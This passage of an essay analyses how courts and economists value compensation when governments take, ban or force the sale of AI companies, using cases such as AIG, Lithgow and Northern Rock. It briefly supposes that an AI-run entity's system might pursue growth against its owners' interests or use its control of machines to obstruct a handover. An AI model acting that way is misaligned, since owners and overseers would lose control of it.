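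*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a post by the blogger jhallard, argues that leading researchers can easily leave if a government takes over their laboratory, and that nobody can seize what they know. jhallard draws on several years of technical work at such a company. Under *Kimball Laundry*, the owners cannot claim compensation for staff who would have left under any buyer. They can still claim the value of keeping staff who would leave only because the government had taken over, because the comparison is with a private buyer.

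An AI-run entity may have a stronger claim than a business run by people. If it owns the system that makes its decisions, a buyer gets management that cannot resign along with the computers. The claim is weaker if the entity rents its model from a supplier that can end the contract when the business changes hands. In jhallard's scenario, a model refuses military requests because of how its developer trained it. Those refusals would greatly reduce its value to the Army, but perhaps not to a freight company, and a court would go by what the freight company would pay.

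As AI does more of a laboratory's research, jhallard expects the laboratory to depend on fewer people and become easier for a government to control. It may also become more expensive to take, because it could lose less of its value if staff left.

### When investors already expect regulation

Share prices also reflect laws that investors think might pass. Suppose the freight business would be worth $100 million if the law never changed, and $20 million if Congress banned AI from running freight companies. If investors think there is a 40 per cent chance of a ban, they will value the business at 0.6 × $100 million + 0.4 × $20 million, or $68 million.

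A court that used the market price would award $68 million. The government could argue for $20 million, because it can often ban an activity without compensation and *Fuller* excludes value that the government could have destroyed in other ways. That argument comes close to the logical conclusion that Rehnquist warned against. If judges accepted it, the government could avoid paying for almost any business it had the power to regulate.

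The owners could argue for $100 million by claiming that the proposed ban and the takeover were parts of one policy, so the government should not benefit from the fear it caused. Powell wrote in his *Fuller* dissent that if the government's decision to take one plot lowers the price of another plot it takes for the same project, it may not take advantage of the lower price. If the ban is a separate proposal, the market price of $68 million seems the best starting point, because a private buyer would have faced the same risk.

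### AIG and the value of a rescue

The most expensive modern test of these rules followed the financial crisis of 2008. American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, was about to run out of cash when the Federal Reserve agreed on 16 September to lend it $85 billion. In return, the government demanded 79.9 per cent of AIG's equity, chose a new chief executive and charged 12 per cent interest. Troubled banks were paying no more than about 3.5 per cent. All but one of AIG's directors accepted the terms, because the alternative was bankruptcy.

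Starr International, a major AIG shareholder controlled by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the United States on behalf of itself and almost 275,000 others. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had the power to make the loan but not to demand equity in return. He called the equity demand an illegal exaction, which means that the government obtained something without legal authority. The takings claim failed because courts treat a government act as a taking only if the law authorised it.

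Wheeler still awarded the shareholders nothing, because he found that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worth zero. The government made $22.7 billion in profit. Wheeler wrote, in a passage quoted by the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Revisiting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Takings Lawsuits*, that common sense suggested giving the money back. But he thought the cases on just compensation required him to measure the owners' loss rather than the government's gain. The Federal Reserve (2015) defended the rescue as legal and its terms as "appropriately tough to protect taxpayers".

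Wheeler compared the takeover with no loan at all, so by his measure the shareholders had lost nothing. If he had compared it with a loan on ordinary terms, they would have lost most of their stake in a company that survived. His approach is reasonable if the government was free to refuse the loan, but it lets a lender who is the only alternative to bankruptcy take almost all of a company without owing its shareholders anything.

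Both sides appealed. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set aside the ruling that the deal was illegal, without deciding whether it was. The judges held that AIG had issued new shares to the government, so any claim over the deal belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. AIG's board had already refused to sue. The judges did not decide what the old shares would have been worth, and remarked that it would be odd to say that diluting a shareholder's stake caused no injury. In March 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

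Wheeler's zero is therefore not a binding precedent, though Britain made a similar assumption when it valued the shares of Northern Rock, a bank it nationalised in 2008. A court might follow the same reasoning if an AI-run entity needed public money to survive, but it would have more reason not to if the government had caused the crisis. jhallard describes how threats of nationalisation could frighten a laboratory's investors until the laboratory needed a federal rescue, which would come with seats on the board. The owners could fairly argue that the court should value the laboratory as if nobody had threatened to nationalise it.

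### How an announcement changes the price

News of a takeover can move a share price in either direction. East India stock jumped in 1833 because the terms were generous. A hostile announcement may frighten away staff and customers before the government has taken anything.

If *p* is the chance that the takeover goes ahead, then, ignoring interest, a share is worth:

*p* × payment + (1 − *p*) × value if the takeover fails

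Suppose a share costs $100 before the announcement. The government promises to pay $100, but the share will be worth only $70 if the plan fails, because customers will have left. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the price falls to $85. If the government promised $150 instead, the price would rise to $110.

The government might promise to pay the share price on the day it takes over. If investors are certain that the takeover will happen, the price and the payment depend on each other, so a price of $50 is as consistent with the promise as one of $500. The government has to fix the price another way, and the obvious one is to use the share price from a date before investors knew about the takeover.

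The US Supreme Court did something similar in *Miller*. On 26 August 1937, Congress gave final approval to a California dam project that included moving a railway. Speculators had already bought brush land nearby and divided it into lots, and a settlement called Boomtown grew up there. The government took some of the land for the railway on 14 December 1938. The Court valued the land as of the date it was taken, but told juries to leave out any increase after August 1937 that came from the project, while still counting increases from other causes.

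Before the cut-off, an Army engineer had already recommended federal money for the project in 1934, and the President had approved construction in 1935. By analogy, a minister's threat or a leaked plan might not freeze the price of an AI company, so investors could gain or lose a great deal before the official decision. Congress could reduce this problem by naming an earlier date in the law or using an average price over several weeks, but a court could still award more if the result was too low.

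Under a 1931 law, the government can take ownership at once if it files a declaration and deposits its own estimate of the compensation with the court. This fixes the date of the taking and stops interest accruing on the amount deposited. The government pays the difference with interest if the final award is higher, and the owners must return the excess if it is lower, as three of the *Miller* landowners had to do after receiving $850 each.

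### How two weeks could change the bill

The date could matter a great deal for a very large company. Suppose an AI company run by people has 15 billion shares and first sells some of them to the public at $100 each. The shares close at $120 on the first day of trading and reach $150 two weeks later. The arithmetic would be the same for an AI-run entity.

US federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion in the financial year that ended in September 2025, according to the Treasury's accounts. The table compares this with the cost of buying every share in the company.

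| Price used | Per share | Whole company | Compared with a year's federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $100 | $1.5 trillion | 29 per cent |
| First day's close | $120 | $1.8 trillion | 35 per cent |
| Two weeks later | $150 | $2.25 trillion | 43 per cent |

Using the last price instead of the offer price adds $750 billion to the bill, more than the federal government collects in seven weeks. If the government deposited $1.5 trillion and a court later awarded $2.25 trillion, the government would also owe 4 per cent interest on the difference, or $30 billion for each year of litigation.

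Under *Olson* and *Miller*, a court would normally value a taking on that day at the last share price, unless the government could show that its own plans had caused the rise. The court would have trouble finding a calmer period to use instead, because the shares would have traded for only two weeks.

The market price may also be a poor guide to the value of the whole company. Suppose the company sold only 5 per cent of its shares to the public. If holders of the other 95 per cent tried to sell at once, the price would probably fall sharply. But buyers of whole companies often pay more than the market price to gain control. A government that wanted only control could spend less by buying just enough shares to outvote the other owners.

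A government that kept the company running would own a valuable business that it could sell later, as the United States did with its AIG shares. If it bought the company to shut it down, it could sell the computers and buildings, but it would have destroyed most of what it had paid for.

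## Compensation in European and international law since 1986

An American court that finds a taking normally awards market value. European governments may pay less, and in one case Britain paid nothing. Under Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted in 1952, a state may deprive people of their possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. The article does not mention compensation, because Britain and other governments opposed an early draft that did. The European Court of Human Rights has nevertheless held that a state must normally pay, since the right to property would otherwise protect very little.

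### Less than market value

In *James and Others v. The United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 1986, London landlords challenged a 1967 law that let tenants with long leases buy their houses. For the less valuable houses, the law set the price as if the tenant had already extended the lease, which greatly reduced the value of the landlord's interest. In at least 25 of 80 cases, the tenant resold the house within a year, at a reported profit of between £32,000 and £182,000. Parliament thought the tenants had a "moral entitlement" to own their homes, and the court accepted this as a reason to pay the landlords less.

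Under *James*, compensation must normally be "reasonably related" to the property's value. It can be less than market value if the state is reforming the economy or correcting a social injustice. Judges accept the legislature's choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". A state can take property without paying only in exceptional circumstances, such as the reunification of Germany.

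Five months later, the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to whole companies in *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986). In 1977 Britain nationalised thirty-one aircraft and shipbuilding companies. Parliament based the compensation on the average price of their shares in the six months to 28 February 1974, the day of the election that brought Labour to power. Most of the shares had never traded, so accountants estimated what they would have sold for on the stock exchange. They usually multiplied a company's after-tax profits, as an investor would have seen them in early 1974, by the price-to-earnings ratio of similar listed companies. The government then subtracted unusually large dividends.

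| Company | Owners' estimate of its value in 1977 | Compensation | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Aircraft Corporation | £350 million | £95 million | 27 per cent |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £37.7 million | £5.3 million | 14 per cent |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £25 million | £14.45 million | 58 per cent |
| Kincaid | £18 million | £3.8 million | 21 per cent |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £16 million | £6 million | 38 per cent |
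| Brooke Marine | £5 million | £1.8 million | 36 per cent |
| Hall Russell | £3.5 million | £1.5 million | 43 per cent |

The owners had an incentive to estimate high, but the profits suggest that their estimates had some merit. Vosper Thornycroft's owner received less than the company had earned before tax in its last full year. British Aircraft Corporation's annual profit before tax almost tripled between 1973 and 1976, while share prices in general rose by about a third from February 1974 to the takeover in April 1977. Most of the growth that the formula ignored therefore came from the company's own performance rather than the general rise in share prices.

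The judges still found no violation. They thought that ministers could reasonably choose a date before talk of nationalisation distorted prices, and that they had to fix one formula for every company in advance. The early date also protected owners whose companies lost value after 1974.

The owners also wanted the extra sum that a buyer pays for control of a company, which averaged 34 per cent in takeovers in early 1977. The judges replied that a nationalising state acts by compulsion and does not have to match a takeover bid. They also doubted that anyone would have bought such large holdings. This doubt was less convincing for Brooke Marine, which two other shipbuilders had discussed buying in 1973–74 for £2.5 million to £3 million, well above the £1.8 million its owners eventually received.

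Even the next government called the terms "grossly unfair". It kept them because many people had already sold shares at prices based on them.

A formula like this would hurt the owners of a fast-growing AI company far more than the owners of a shipbuilder. If the company's value doubled every year, a price fixed three years before the takeover would be an eighth of the company's value at the takeover. A court might decide that an eighth was not reasonably related to that value, but *Lithgow* did not set a minimum payment.

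### Nothing for Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had more assets than debts on paper in August 2007, but it could no longer borrow the money it needed from week to week. Depositors withdrew £4.45 billion within days of learning this. The Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion by the end of the year, and the Treasury guaranteed its deposits. Ministers found no private buyer that could manage without further public support, so they nationalised the bank in February 2008. Its shares were then trading at 90p, which valued the bank at £379 million.

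The Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 required an independent valuer to assume that all this support had ended and that the bank would get no more. A further order also required him to assume that the bank could not continue trading and was in administration, a form of insolvency. On those assumptions, he valued the shares at zero.

Judge Wheeler later awarded AIG's shareholders nothing, based on what would have happened without the government's loan. In Britain, Parliament had written that test into law before anyone valued the shares, so the courts had much less to decide.

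The shares' value still depended largely on how the imaginary bank had repaid its loans. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011), the valuer assumed that the bank had sold assets to raise the money just before nationalisation. Former shareholders said he should have either subtracted assets at their value in the bank's accounts or assumed that the Bank of England had demanded its money but not yet received it, and that the shares had substantial value on either basis. The tribunal upheld the valuer's approach.

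Shareholders had already challenged the assumptions themselves. In *SRM Global* (2009), the English Court of Appeal held that the assumptions put shareholders where they would have been if the Bank of England had never helped. The claimants then went to the European Court of Human Rights, where they pointed out in *Grainger and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2012) that the Bank had charged a penal rate of interest and that ministers expected to sell Northern Rock at a profit. The judges unanimously rejected the claim as "manifestly ill-founded". They said that the state had no duty to lend, and that letting shareholders keep value created by public loans would encourage other banks to take risks and rely on a rescue.

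This is a good reason not to pay the full £379 million, since that price depended on public support. It is a weaker reason for assuming insolvency, because ministers had nationalised the bank to avoid it. But an AI-run entity that stayed in business only because of emergency public loans could expect similar treatment.

### A forced sale at a poor price

In December 2022 British ministers ordered the investment group LetterOne to sell Upp, a broadband start-up in the east of England. They feared that the Russian state could put pressure on LetterOne's ultimate owners, who were Russian. The group had bought Upp as an empty company for £100 in January 2021 and invested £143.7 million in it. Before the purchase, an official had told the group that she "could not imagine" the minister intervening under the security law then before Parliament. LetterOne ended up with one viable bidder, which knew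 that the group had to sell, and received much less than it had invested.

In the Court of Appeal case *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025), LetterOne asked the government to pay the difference between the sale price and fair market value. Lord Justice Singh rejected the claim because LetterOne had been free to choose any buyer that posed no security risk and had kept the proceeds. Parliament had also provided for compensation in other laws but not in the security law. He also thought a long argument about the company's fair value could delay removing the risk.

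Lord Justice Laws's reasoning in the earlier case *SRM Global* helps LetterOne. He said that a state could pay much less than market value when full payment would defeat its purpose, as it would if the aim was to redistribute wealth. LetterOne's owners would have lost control of Upp even if the government had paid LetterOne in full. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026) raises this issue. The court gave LetterOne permission to appeal in March 2026 and scheduled the hearing for 10 November. If LetterOne wins, the government may have to make up any shortfall in the price when it forces the sale of an AI company. The security law already requires buyers of many British AI businesses to notify ministers in advance.

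### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany closed its nuclear power stations without taking them over, which is closer to banning an AI model than to seizing one. In 2002 it gave each station a fixed amount of electricity to produce before closing, but set no final date. In December 2010 a new government extended the stations' lives by an average of twelve years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it cancelled the extension and set closing dates. Energy companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

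Under German law, an expropriation requires the state or another party to acquire the property. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2016 that the nuclear plant closures were not an expropriation because nobody had acquired any property. But a law that only limits the use of property must still treat owners fairly, which sometimes requires payment or a transitional arrangement. *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016) explains how the judges treated each loss.

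| Loss | Did the state have to make up for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity allowed in 2002 that two companies could no longer produce in their own stations | Yes | The allowance had itself compensated them for the original decision to close the stations, and their competitors could use all of theirs |
| The twelve-year extension of 2010 | No | It was a recent political decision, and the companies had done nothing to earn it |
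| Money invested because of the extension between December 2010 and March 2011 | Yes | The legislature had encouraged the companies to rely on it |

Instead of paying cash for the first loss, the state could have changed the order in which stations closed so that the companies could use up their allowances.

The Federal Constitutional Court gave the legislature until June 2018 to fix the law, and ruled in 2020 that the legislature had still not done so. The government and the companies settled in 2021 for about €2.428 billion. According to Clean Energy Wire, the Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million, while two other companies shared the rest. About €2.3 billion was for lost electricity generation. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* gives the rate as €33.22 per megawatt-hour, which implies about 69 million megawatt-hours.

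By analogy, a German ban on an AI model would probably not be an expropriation, even if it made the model worthless. The owner's claim would depend on what the state had promised. A developer that spent heavily because a law had just guaranteed it ten years of operation would have a good case for recovering that spending, though not its expected profits.

### What foreign investors can claim

The judges in *Lithgow* decided only what Britain owed its own nationals. Protocol 1 also refers to the "general principles of international law", but the judges held that these protect only foreigners, partly because foreigners usually have no vote on the laws that take their property. In November 1986, Lord Harris of High Cross asked ministers whether the judgment contradicted the principle of "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, which British governments had supported (Hansard, 1986).

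Many investment treaties require "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation for expropriation, or use similar wording. The phrase comes from the US Secretary of State Cordell Hull, who used it in 1938 when Mexico expropriated land owned by Americans. Adequate compensation usually means the market value just before the expropriation or just before the public learned of it, whichever was earlier. Prompt means without undue delay, and effective means in money that the investor can take out of the country. Most of these treaties let the investor take the state to international arbitration instead of relying on the state's own courts.

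Vattenfall used this right to claim just under €4.7 billion from Germany, according to Greentech Media, more than three times what it received in the settlement. The Daily Herald reported that the companies had to drop all their lawsuits, including this arbitration. Vattenfall and RWE were paid at the same rate for their lost electricity, although RWE, as a German company, had no such claim against Germany. The arbitration may still have persuaded the government to offer all the companies more.

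Treaties offer less protection against ordinary regulation. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company's Swiss arm challenged rules that allowed only one version of each cigarette brand and required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the packet. The arbitrators rejected its claim of expropriation because the business still had substantial value and Uruguay had used its normal power to protect public health. They also ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. Under some newer treaties, non-discriminatory rules to protect health, safety or the environment count as expropriation only in rare circumstances. Under such a treaty, a government would have a good defence for a general AI safety rule, but not for taking over an AI company's shares.

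If an entity has investors in many countries, owners of identical shares may therefore receive different payments. Suppose a European state nationalises an AI-run entity worth €10 billion under a formula that pays €4 billion, and treaties protect the foreign investors who own 30 per cent of it. The other owners receive €2.8 billion. The foreign investors would receive €1.2 billion under the formula, but an arbitration tribunal could raise this to €3 billion. The state would then pay €5.8 billion, 45 per cent more than planned.

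### Choosing where to incorporate

Owners can try to obtain this protection by placing a holding company in a country whose treaty provides it. Many treaties treat a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated, whoever owns it. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), arbitrators let a Lithuanian company bring a claim against Ukraine although Ukrainians owned 99 per cent of it. An AI-run entity could similarly hold its data centres through a company in a country that has a strong treaty with the state where the centres are located. In the example above, holding all the shares this way would raise the possible bill from €4 billion to €10 billion.

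The owners would have to reorganise the company early. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia announced that it would require plain cigarette packets. In 2015 arbitrators refused to hear its claim because it had reorganised to gain treaty protection when it could already foresee the dispute. Some treaties also let a state deny protection to a company with no real business in the country where it is incorporated. Reorganising in this way rarely works within the European Union, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that arbitration clauses in treaties between member states conflict with EU law.

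The United States has no investment treaty that would let a British or German company bring such a claim against it, although its trade agreement with Singapore allows Singaporean investors to do so. Treaty protection adds most in countries whose own law allows compensation below market value. It would add less in the United States anyway, because American courts already award market value for a seizure.

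Foreign incorporation also makes an entity harder to dissolve, because one state cannot normally cancel a charter granted by another. But the state where the entity's computers are located can still seize them or switch them off. That state could also protect itself in advance by making local incorporation and a purchase formula conditions of a licence to operate, much as the Crown did when it granted Vancouver Island to the Hudson's Bay Company. Investors who bought shares after that would find it harder to argue that they had expected more than the formula provided.

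## Does the promise of payment make matters better or worse

Courts usually set compensation after a government has acted, but investors think about it before they spend money. If they expect the state to pay for a business it shuts down, they may build businesses that nobody should build. If they expect nothing, they may avoid useful projects, and officials may close or seize property too readily. Most research on this problem concerns land, but the reasoning applies to any investment that a government may later take or ban.

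### The cost of paying and the cost of refusing

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, compared two costs. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to agree payments for the claim in question and for similar claims that would follow. Demoralisation costs are the distress of owners who get nothing and of people who sympathise with them, plus the output lost because they, and others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less. By this test, a government should pay if settlement costs are lower than demoralisation costs, but should drop the measure if even the lower of the two exceeds what the measure is worth.

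Suppose closing a business would bring the public $50 million more in benefits than it costs the owners. If lawyers and valuers would cost $5 million, and refusing to pay would deter investment worth $20 million, the government should pay. If instead thousands of small firms could make similar claims, and settling them all would cost $30 million, the government should close the business without paying. The compensation itself is not counted as a cost, because it only moves money from taxpayers to owners. But raising the money discourages some work and investment, and Fischel (1996) includes this loss in *The Political Economy of Just Compensation* when he considers whether governments should pay people they draft into the army.

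Michelman suggested that a loss caused by government discourages people more than an earthquake does because they can insure against random losses and stop worrying about them, whereas a majority can choose its victims, so owners keep worrying and spend money defending themselves. He did not claim to have proved that people think this way. If they do, the case for paying is strongest when one owner suffers a large and distinctive loss, or when the measure's benefits are doubtful. It is weaker when a rule burdens many owners who also benefit from it. A company that the government singles out for closure therefore has a better claim to compensation than one that has to obey the same safety rule as its competitors.

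### An owner who is sure of being paid

*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that full compensation can make owners invest too much. Suppose an AI-run freight business costs $100 million to build and will earn $150 million if it proves safe enough to run. There is a 40 per cent chance that it will prove too dangerous and the state will have to shut it down before it earns anything, leaving nothing of value. Its expected value is therefore 60 per cent of $150 million, or $90 million, which is less than it costs, so nobody should build it.

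Investors who expect no compensation will reach the same conclusion. Investors who are sure of full compensation will receive $150 million whatever happens, so they will build and make $50 million. Taxpayers can expect to pay 40 per cent of $150 million, or $60 million. The difference between the investors' gain and the taxpayers' loss is the $10 million that society loses on the project.

Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, set out the general version. An owner spends *x* on improving land, which is then worth *V*(*x*). There is a chance *p* that the government will take the land for a public use worth *B*, destroying the improvements, and pay compensation of *C*(*x*). The expected gain to society is:

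*pB* + (1 − *p*)*V*(*x*) − *x*

The owner's expected gain is:

*pC*(*x*) + (1 − *p*)*V*(*x*) − *x*

An owner spends too much if compensation rises with spending, but spends the amount that is best for society if compensation is a fixed sum. Zero is the best-known fixed sum, but a larger one would work equally well.

Zero compensation stops working if owners can influence the government's decision to take their property. An owner who expects no compensation may then overspend to make the property too valuable to take. An AI company could similarly make hospitals and ports depend on its model, so that a shutdown would do the public more harm.

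Lee (2019), in *Uncompensated Takings*, doubts that overinvestment matters much in practice, because owners can seldom estimate the chance of a taking. In the freight example, compensation changes the investors' decision only if the chance of a shutdown is more than one in three. Few homeowners face such a risk, but an AI developer might if legislators were already debating a ban. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, found that compensation does not affect investment in a model where landowners themselves authorise the government to acquire land. That result is less relevant to an AI company, whose investors would be a small share of the taxpayers who pay for its closure.

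### Legal change as a business risk

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument from land to legal changes in general. He thought investors should treat the risk of a new law much like the risk of a new competitor, and that markets usually handle both risks better than government relief does. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compared the problem to building on a flood plain. If the government pays for flood damage, owners keep the profits from building there while taxpayers bear the losses, so owners build too much.

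A company whose product may prove harmful has a reason to make less of it, and to look for dangers first, if it expects no payment after a ban. Kaplow would sometimes go further and charge the company for harm the product did before the ban. A company that expected this would consider all the harm, including any that regulators were slow to notice.

Kaplow accepted that this leaves owners with more risk, but he thought they could reduce it themselves. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, and others can buy insurance. In the freight example, a fair premium for $150 million of cover would be $60 million, which would bring the total cost to $160 million, so the investors would not build. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow used a formal model and found that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance makes people less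 careful.

However, this kind of insurance hardly exists. Shavell, in *Risk Aversion and the Optimality of Attenuated Legal Change*, attributes this mainly to a new law affecting everyone at once. An insurer that covers 40,000 cars worth $25,000 each, with a 1 per cent chance of theft, needs reserves of only about $12 million. If it sold the same $1 billion of cover against a single change in the law, it would need reserves of the full $1 billion, however unlikely the change. Masur and Nash (2010) also examined this gap but, according to Shavell, still thought that relief should be rare.

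The lack of insurance matters little to a fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies, but more to a founder whose savings are all in one business. Shavell proposes making new rules somewhat milder when the people they affect cannot insure. That could work for a limit on computing power, but it's hard to see how a government could apply it to a system it has to switch off completely.

These arguments also assume that whoever decides how much to invest cares about the owners' profit, which is reasonable for an AI company run by people. In an AI-run entity, however, an AI system might pursue growth that no longer benefits the owners. The risk of an unpaid shutdown would then discourage people from providing the original capital, but might not stop the system from reinvesting the business's earnings.

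### When paying is right

Suppose in the 40 per cent case the state takes over the freight business and keeps it running instead of shutting it down. The business is then worth $150 million whoever owns it, so society gains $50 million if someone builds it. Investors who expect no compensation will still value it at $90 million and refuse to build it. Full compensation is now the right policy, because the takeover no longer destroys the investment's value.

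Sir Michael Hicks Beach made a similar argument in 1899, when he said that the Royal Niger Company would have spent less on its territory if it had expected to lose it. He could defend reimbursing that spending to the extent that Britain kept using what the company had built.

Payment can also be right if the government would otherwise close a business that it should leave alone. Suppose that the freight business, in the 40 per cent case, would cause only $30 million of harm. A government that pays nothing might close it anyway, destroying $150 million of value to prevent that harm. If the government had to pay $150 million, it would have a reason to leave the business open.

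| What happens in the 40 per cent case | Net value to society if the state acts sensibly | Investors' expected profit if the state does not pay | Investors' expected profit if the state must pay full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The business is too dangerous and must close | −$10 million | −$10 million | $50 million |
| The state takes it over and keeps it running | $50 million | −$10 million | $50 million |
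| It would cause $30 million of harm | $38 million | −$10 million, because the state closes it | $50 million, because the state leaves it open |

Blume and colleagues called the mistake in the last row "fiscal illusion", meaning that officials ignore costs that do not appear in their budget. They accepted that compensation might be needed to correct it. *Taking Compensation Private* (2006) goes further and argues that payment is the only meaningful limit left on the power to take property, because American courts interpret "public use" so broadly.

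Kaplow replied that officials do not receive the benefits of their decisions either. If an agency had to pay $150 million to prevent $200 million of harm to the public, its budget would show only the payment, and it might leave a dangerous business open. Some evidence suggests that payment discourages action. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, who found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. The study does not show whether the extra roads were worth building. *Insuring Takings Claims* describes a similar risk for local governments, which generally cannot insure against claims that a regulation is a taking, so they may regulate too little when owners threaten to sue.

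Miceli and Segerson suggest that a government should pay only when it acts inefficiently. It would pay nothing for closing the dangerous business in the first row and $150 million for closing the fairly harmless one in the last. They assume that a taking destroys the owner's investment, so their model does not determine what the state should pay for a business it keeps running. Kaplow objects that anyone who could reliably identify a bad decision should simply stop the government from making it.

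Miceli and Segerson also describe Hermalin's 1995 proposal, under which the owner gets no compensation but can keep the property by paying the government what the public would gain from taking it. In the last row, the investors would pay $30 million to stay open, and their expected profit would be $38 million, equal to the project's value to society. But officials would have to state the harm honestly, and the people at risk might reasonably object to a company buying permission to endanger them.

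### Payment as the price of consent

A government may also pay because the owners can block a reform. Kaplow cites taxi owners and broadcasters who have paid a great deal for licences and will fight any plan to open their industry to competition. Suppose closing a business would spare the public $20 million of harm a year, but its owners could delay the closure for four years. Ignoring interest, the public would be better off paying them any amount less than $80 million to close now than waiting.

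Supporters of this approach argue that a good reform produces enough benefit to compensate everyone who loses, while a bad one does not. Kaplow answers that governments may pay only the losers with political influence, and can buy support for bad reforms in the same way. If companies expect payment when they lose a privilege, they also have more reason to lobby for privileges. Lee adds that governments do not usually pay the opponents of their policies, so an exception for property owners needs a justification.

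The settlements of 1833 and 1869 partly support the argument, because both paid owners who could have obstructed a transfer. But the Métis, whom nobody had paid or consulted, held up the handover at Red River until July 1870. Paying the owners therefore does not help much if someone else can block the change. An AI-run entity could present the same problem if its AI system controlled the machines, though whether anyone could pay such a system to cooperate is a separate question.

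### Four ways to limit the problem

If a government is going to help the owners of a dangerous product, Kaplow thinks cash usually does less damage than exempting existing products or delaying the rule. Cash gives owners the wrong incentive beforehand, but the product still disappears. The table applies different payment rules to the original example, in which the freight business should not be built.

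| Rule | Investors' expected profit | Do they build? | Taxpayers' expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −$10 million | No | Nothing |
| Full value | $50 million | Yes | $60 million |
| Cost of building | $30 million | Yes | $40 million |
| Fixed price of $20 million | −$2 million | No | Nothing |
| Compulsory insurance at a fair premium | −$10 million | No | Nothing |

Cooter proposed in 1985 that the government acquire an option to take land later at an agreed price. Fixing the price in advance works best when an investment is worth making but its size needs limiting. Suppose the owners of a sound business could spend $50 million on an extension that would earn $70 million if the business stayed open. A 40 per cent chance of closure reduces the extension's value to society to $42 million, less than it would cost to build. Owners who expected full compensation would build it anyway,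 but owners with a fixed price would not, because the price would not rise to cover the extension.

A fixed price is less reliable at preventing a business that should not exist. In the original example, the investors would build if the fixed price were above $25 million, because a 40 per cent chance of receiving $25 million would offset their expected loss. Officials would also have to set the price years ahead. If the business became worth more than the price, officials might be tempted to take it for less than its value, and the owners might overspend to make a taking less likely. If the price were too high, the owners might invest too little, hoping the government would buy them out.

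Repaying what investors spent, instead of the company's market value, reduces the taxpayers' bill by a third in this example, but it does not stop any bad projects. Investors who are sure of recovering their costs will start anything that would make a profit if it survived, just as they would with full compensation. With a 40 per cent chance of closure, a $100 million project is worth building only if it would earn more than about $167 million if it survived, but under either rule investors would build it for anything over $100 million. Repaying costs also gives a company little reason to control them, as Sydney Buxton warned in the debate over the Niger company.

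Compulsory insurance makes investors pay for the risk of closure before they build, but it works only if the insurer estimates that risk correctly. An insurer that put the chance of closure at 20 per cent would charge a $30 million premium, and the investors would go ahead. Lee points out that a good estimate might require confidential information about the government's plans. He also expects insurers to lobby against takings, and they may be more effective than scattered owners. The state could provide the insurance itself, but then companies would lobby for lower premiums.

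A rule of no payment for foreseeable harm would leave investors to bear a danger they knew about, while protecting those whom a new law took by surprise. Its weakness is that it partly determines what investors can foresee. As Kaplow notes, whether people expect compensation depends on whether governments usually pay it. A court might also struggle to decide what a developer should have known about a new kind of AI system, especially after an accident had made the danger obvious.

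The rule could also encourage concealment. Miceli and Segerson describe landowners who fear unpaid restrictions and so may cut down their trees early, or hide the fact that an endangered species lives there. Before investors have spent any money, the threat of an unpaid shutdown gives them a reason to look for dangers. Once they have spent $100 million on the freight business, reporting a danger could cost them the $150 million they expect to earn. In 2000, Innes proposed compensating landowners only if they had managed their land efficiently. A similar rule for AI could pay developers who tested their systems properly and reported what they found, but a court would have to decide how much testing was enough.

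## Taking shares or control for less than the market price, 2025 to 2026

If the US government seized an AI company's shares, a court would normally make it pay their market value, which for the largest companies can exceed a trillion dollars. In 2025 and 2026 politicians and commentators discussed cheaper ways to gain a stake or control. The government could make companies pay a tax in shares, bargain for shares, seize only the shares that carry control, or wait for the share price to collapse. All of these ideas concern AI companies run by people.

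### A tax paid in shares

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. He argued that the companies had built their models from humanity's books, art, code and research, mostly without permission or payment. On 18 June he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate.

The U.S. Senate bill applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This includes revenue from running AI data centres, making chips for them, making advanced robots, and developing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The tax would fall on a chipmaker such as Nvidia as well as on OpenAI and Anthropic. It would probably miss an AI-run freight business that rented its model, because the definitions depend on what a company produces, not on who or what makes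 its decisions.

A company with other interests would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest. Alphabet, for example, could no longer own both its Gemini models and YouTube. The tax would then apply only to the separated AI company.

Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury, free of charge, until the Treasury held half of every class. This would override any limit in the company's own rules on how many shares it could issue. The bill offers existing owners no compensation.

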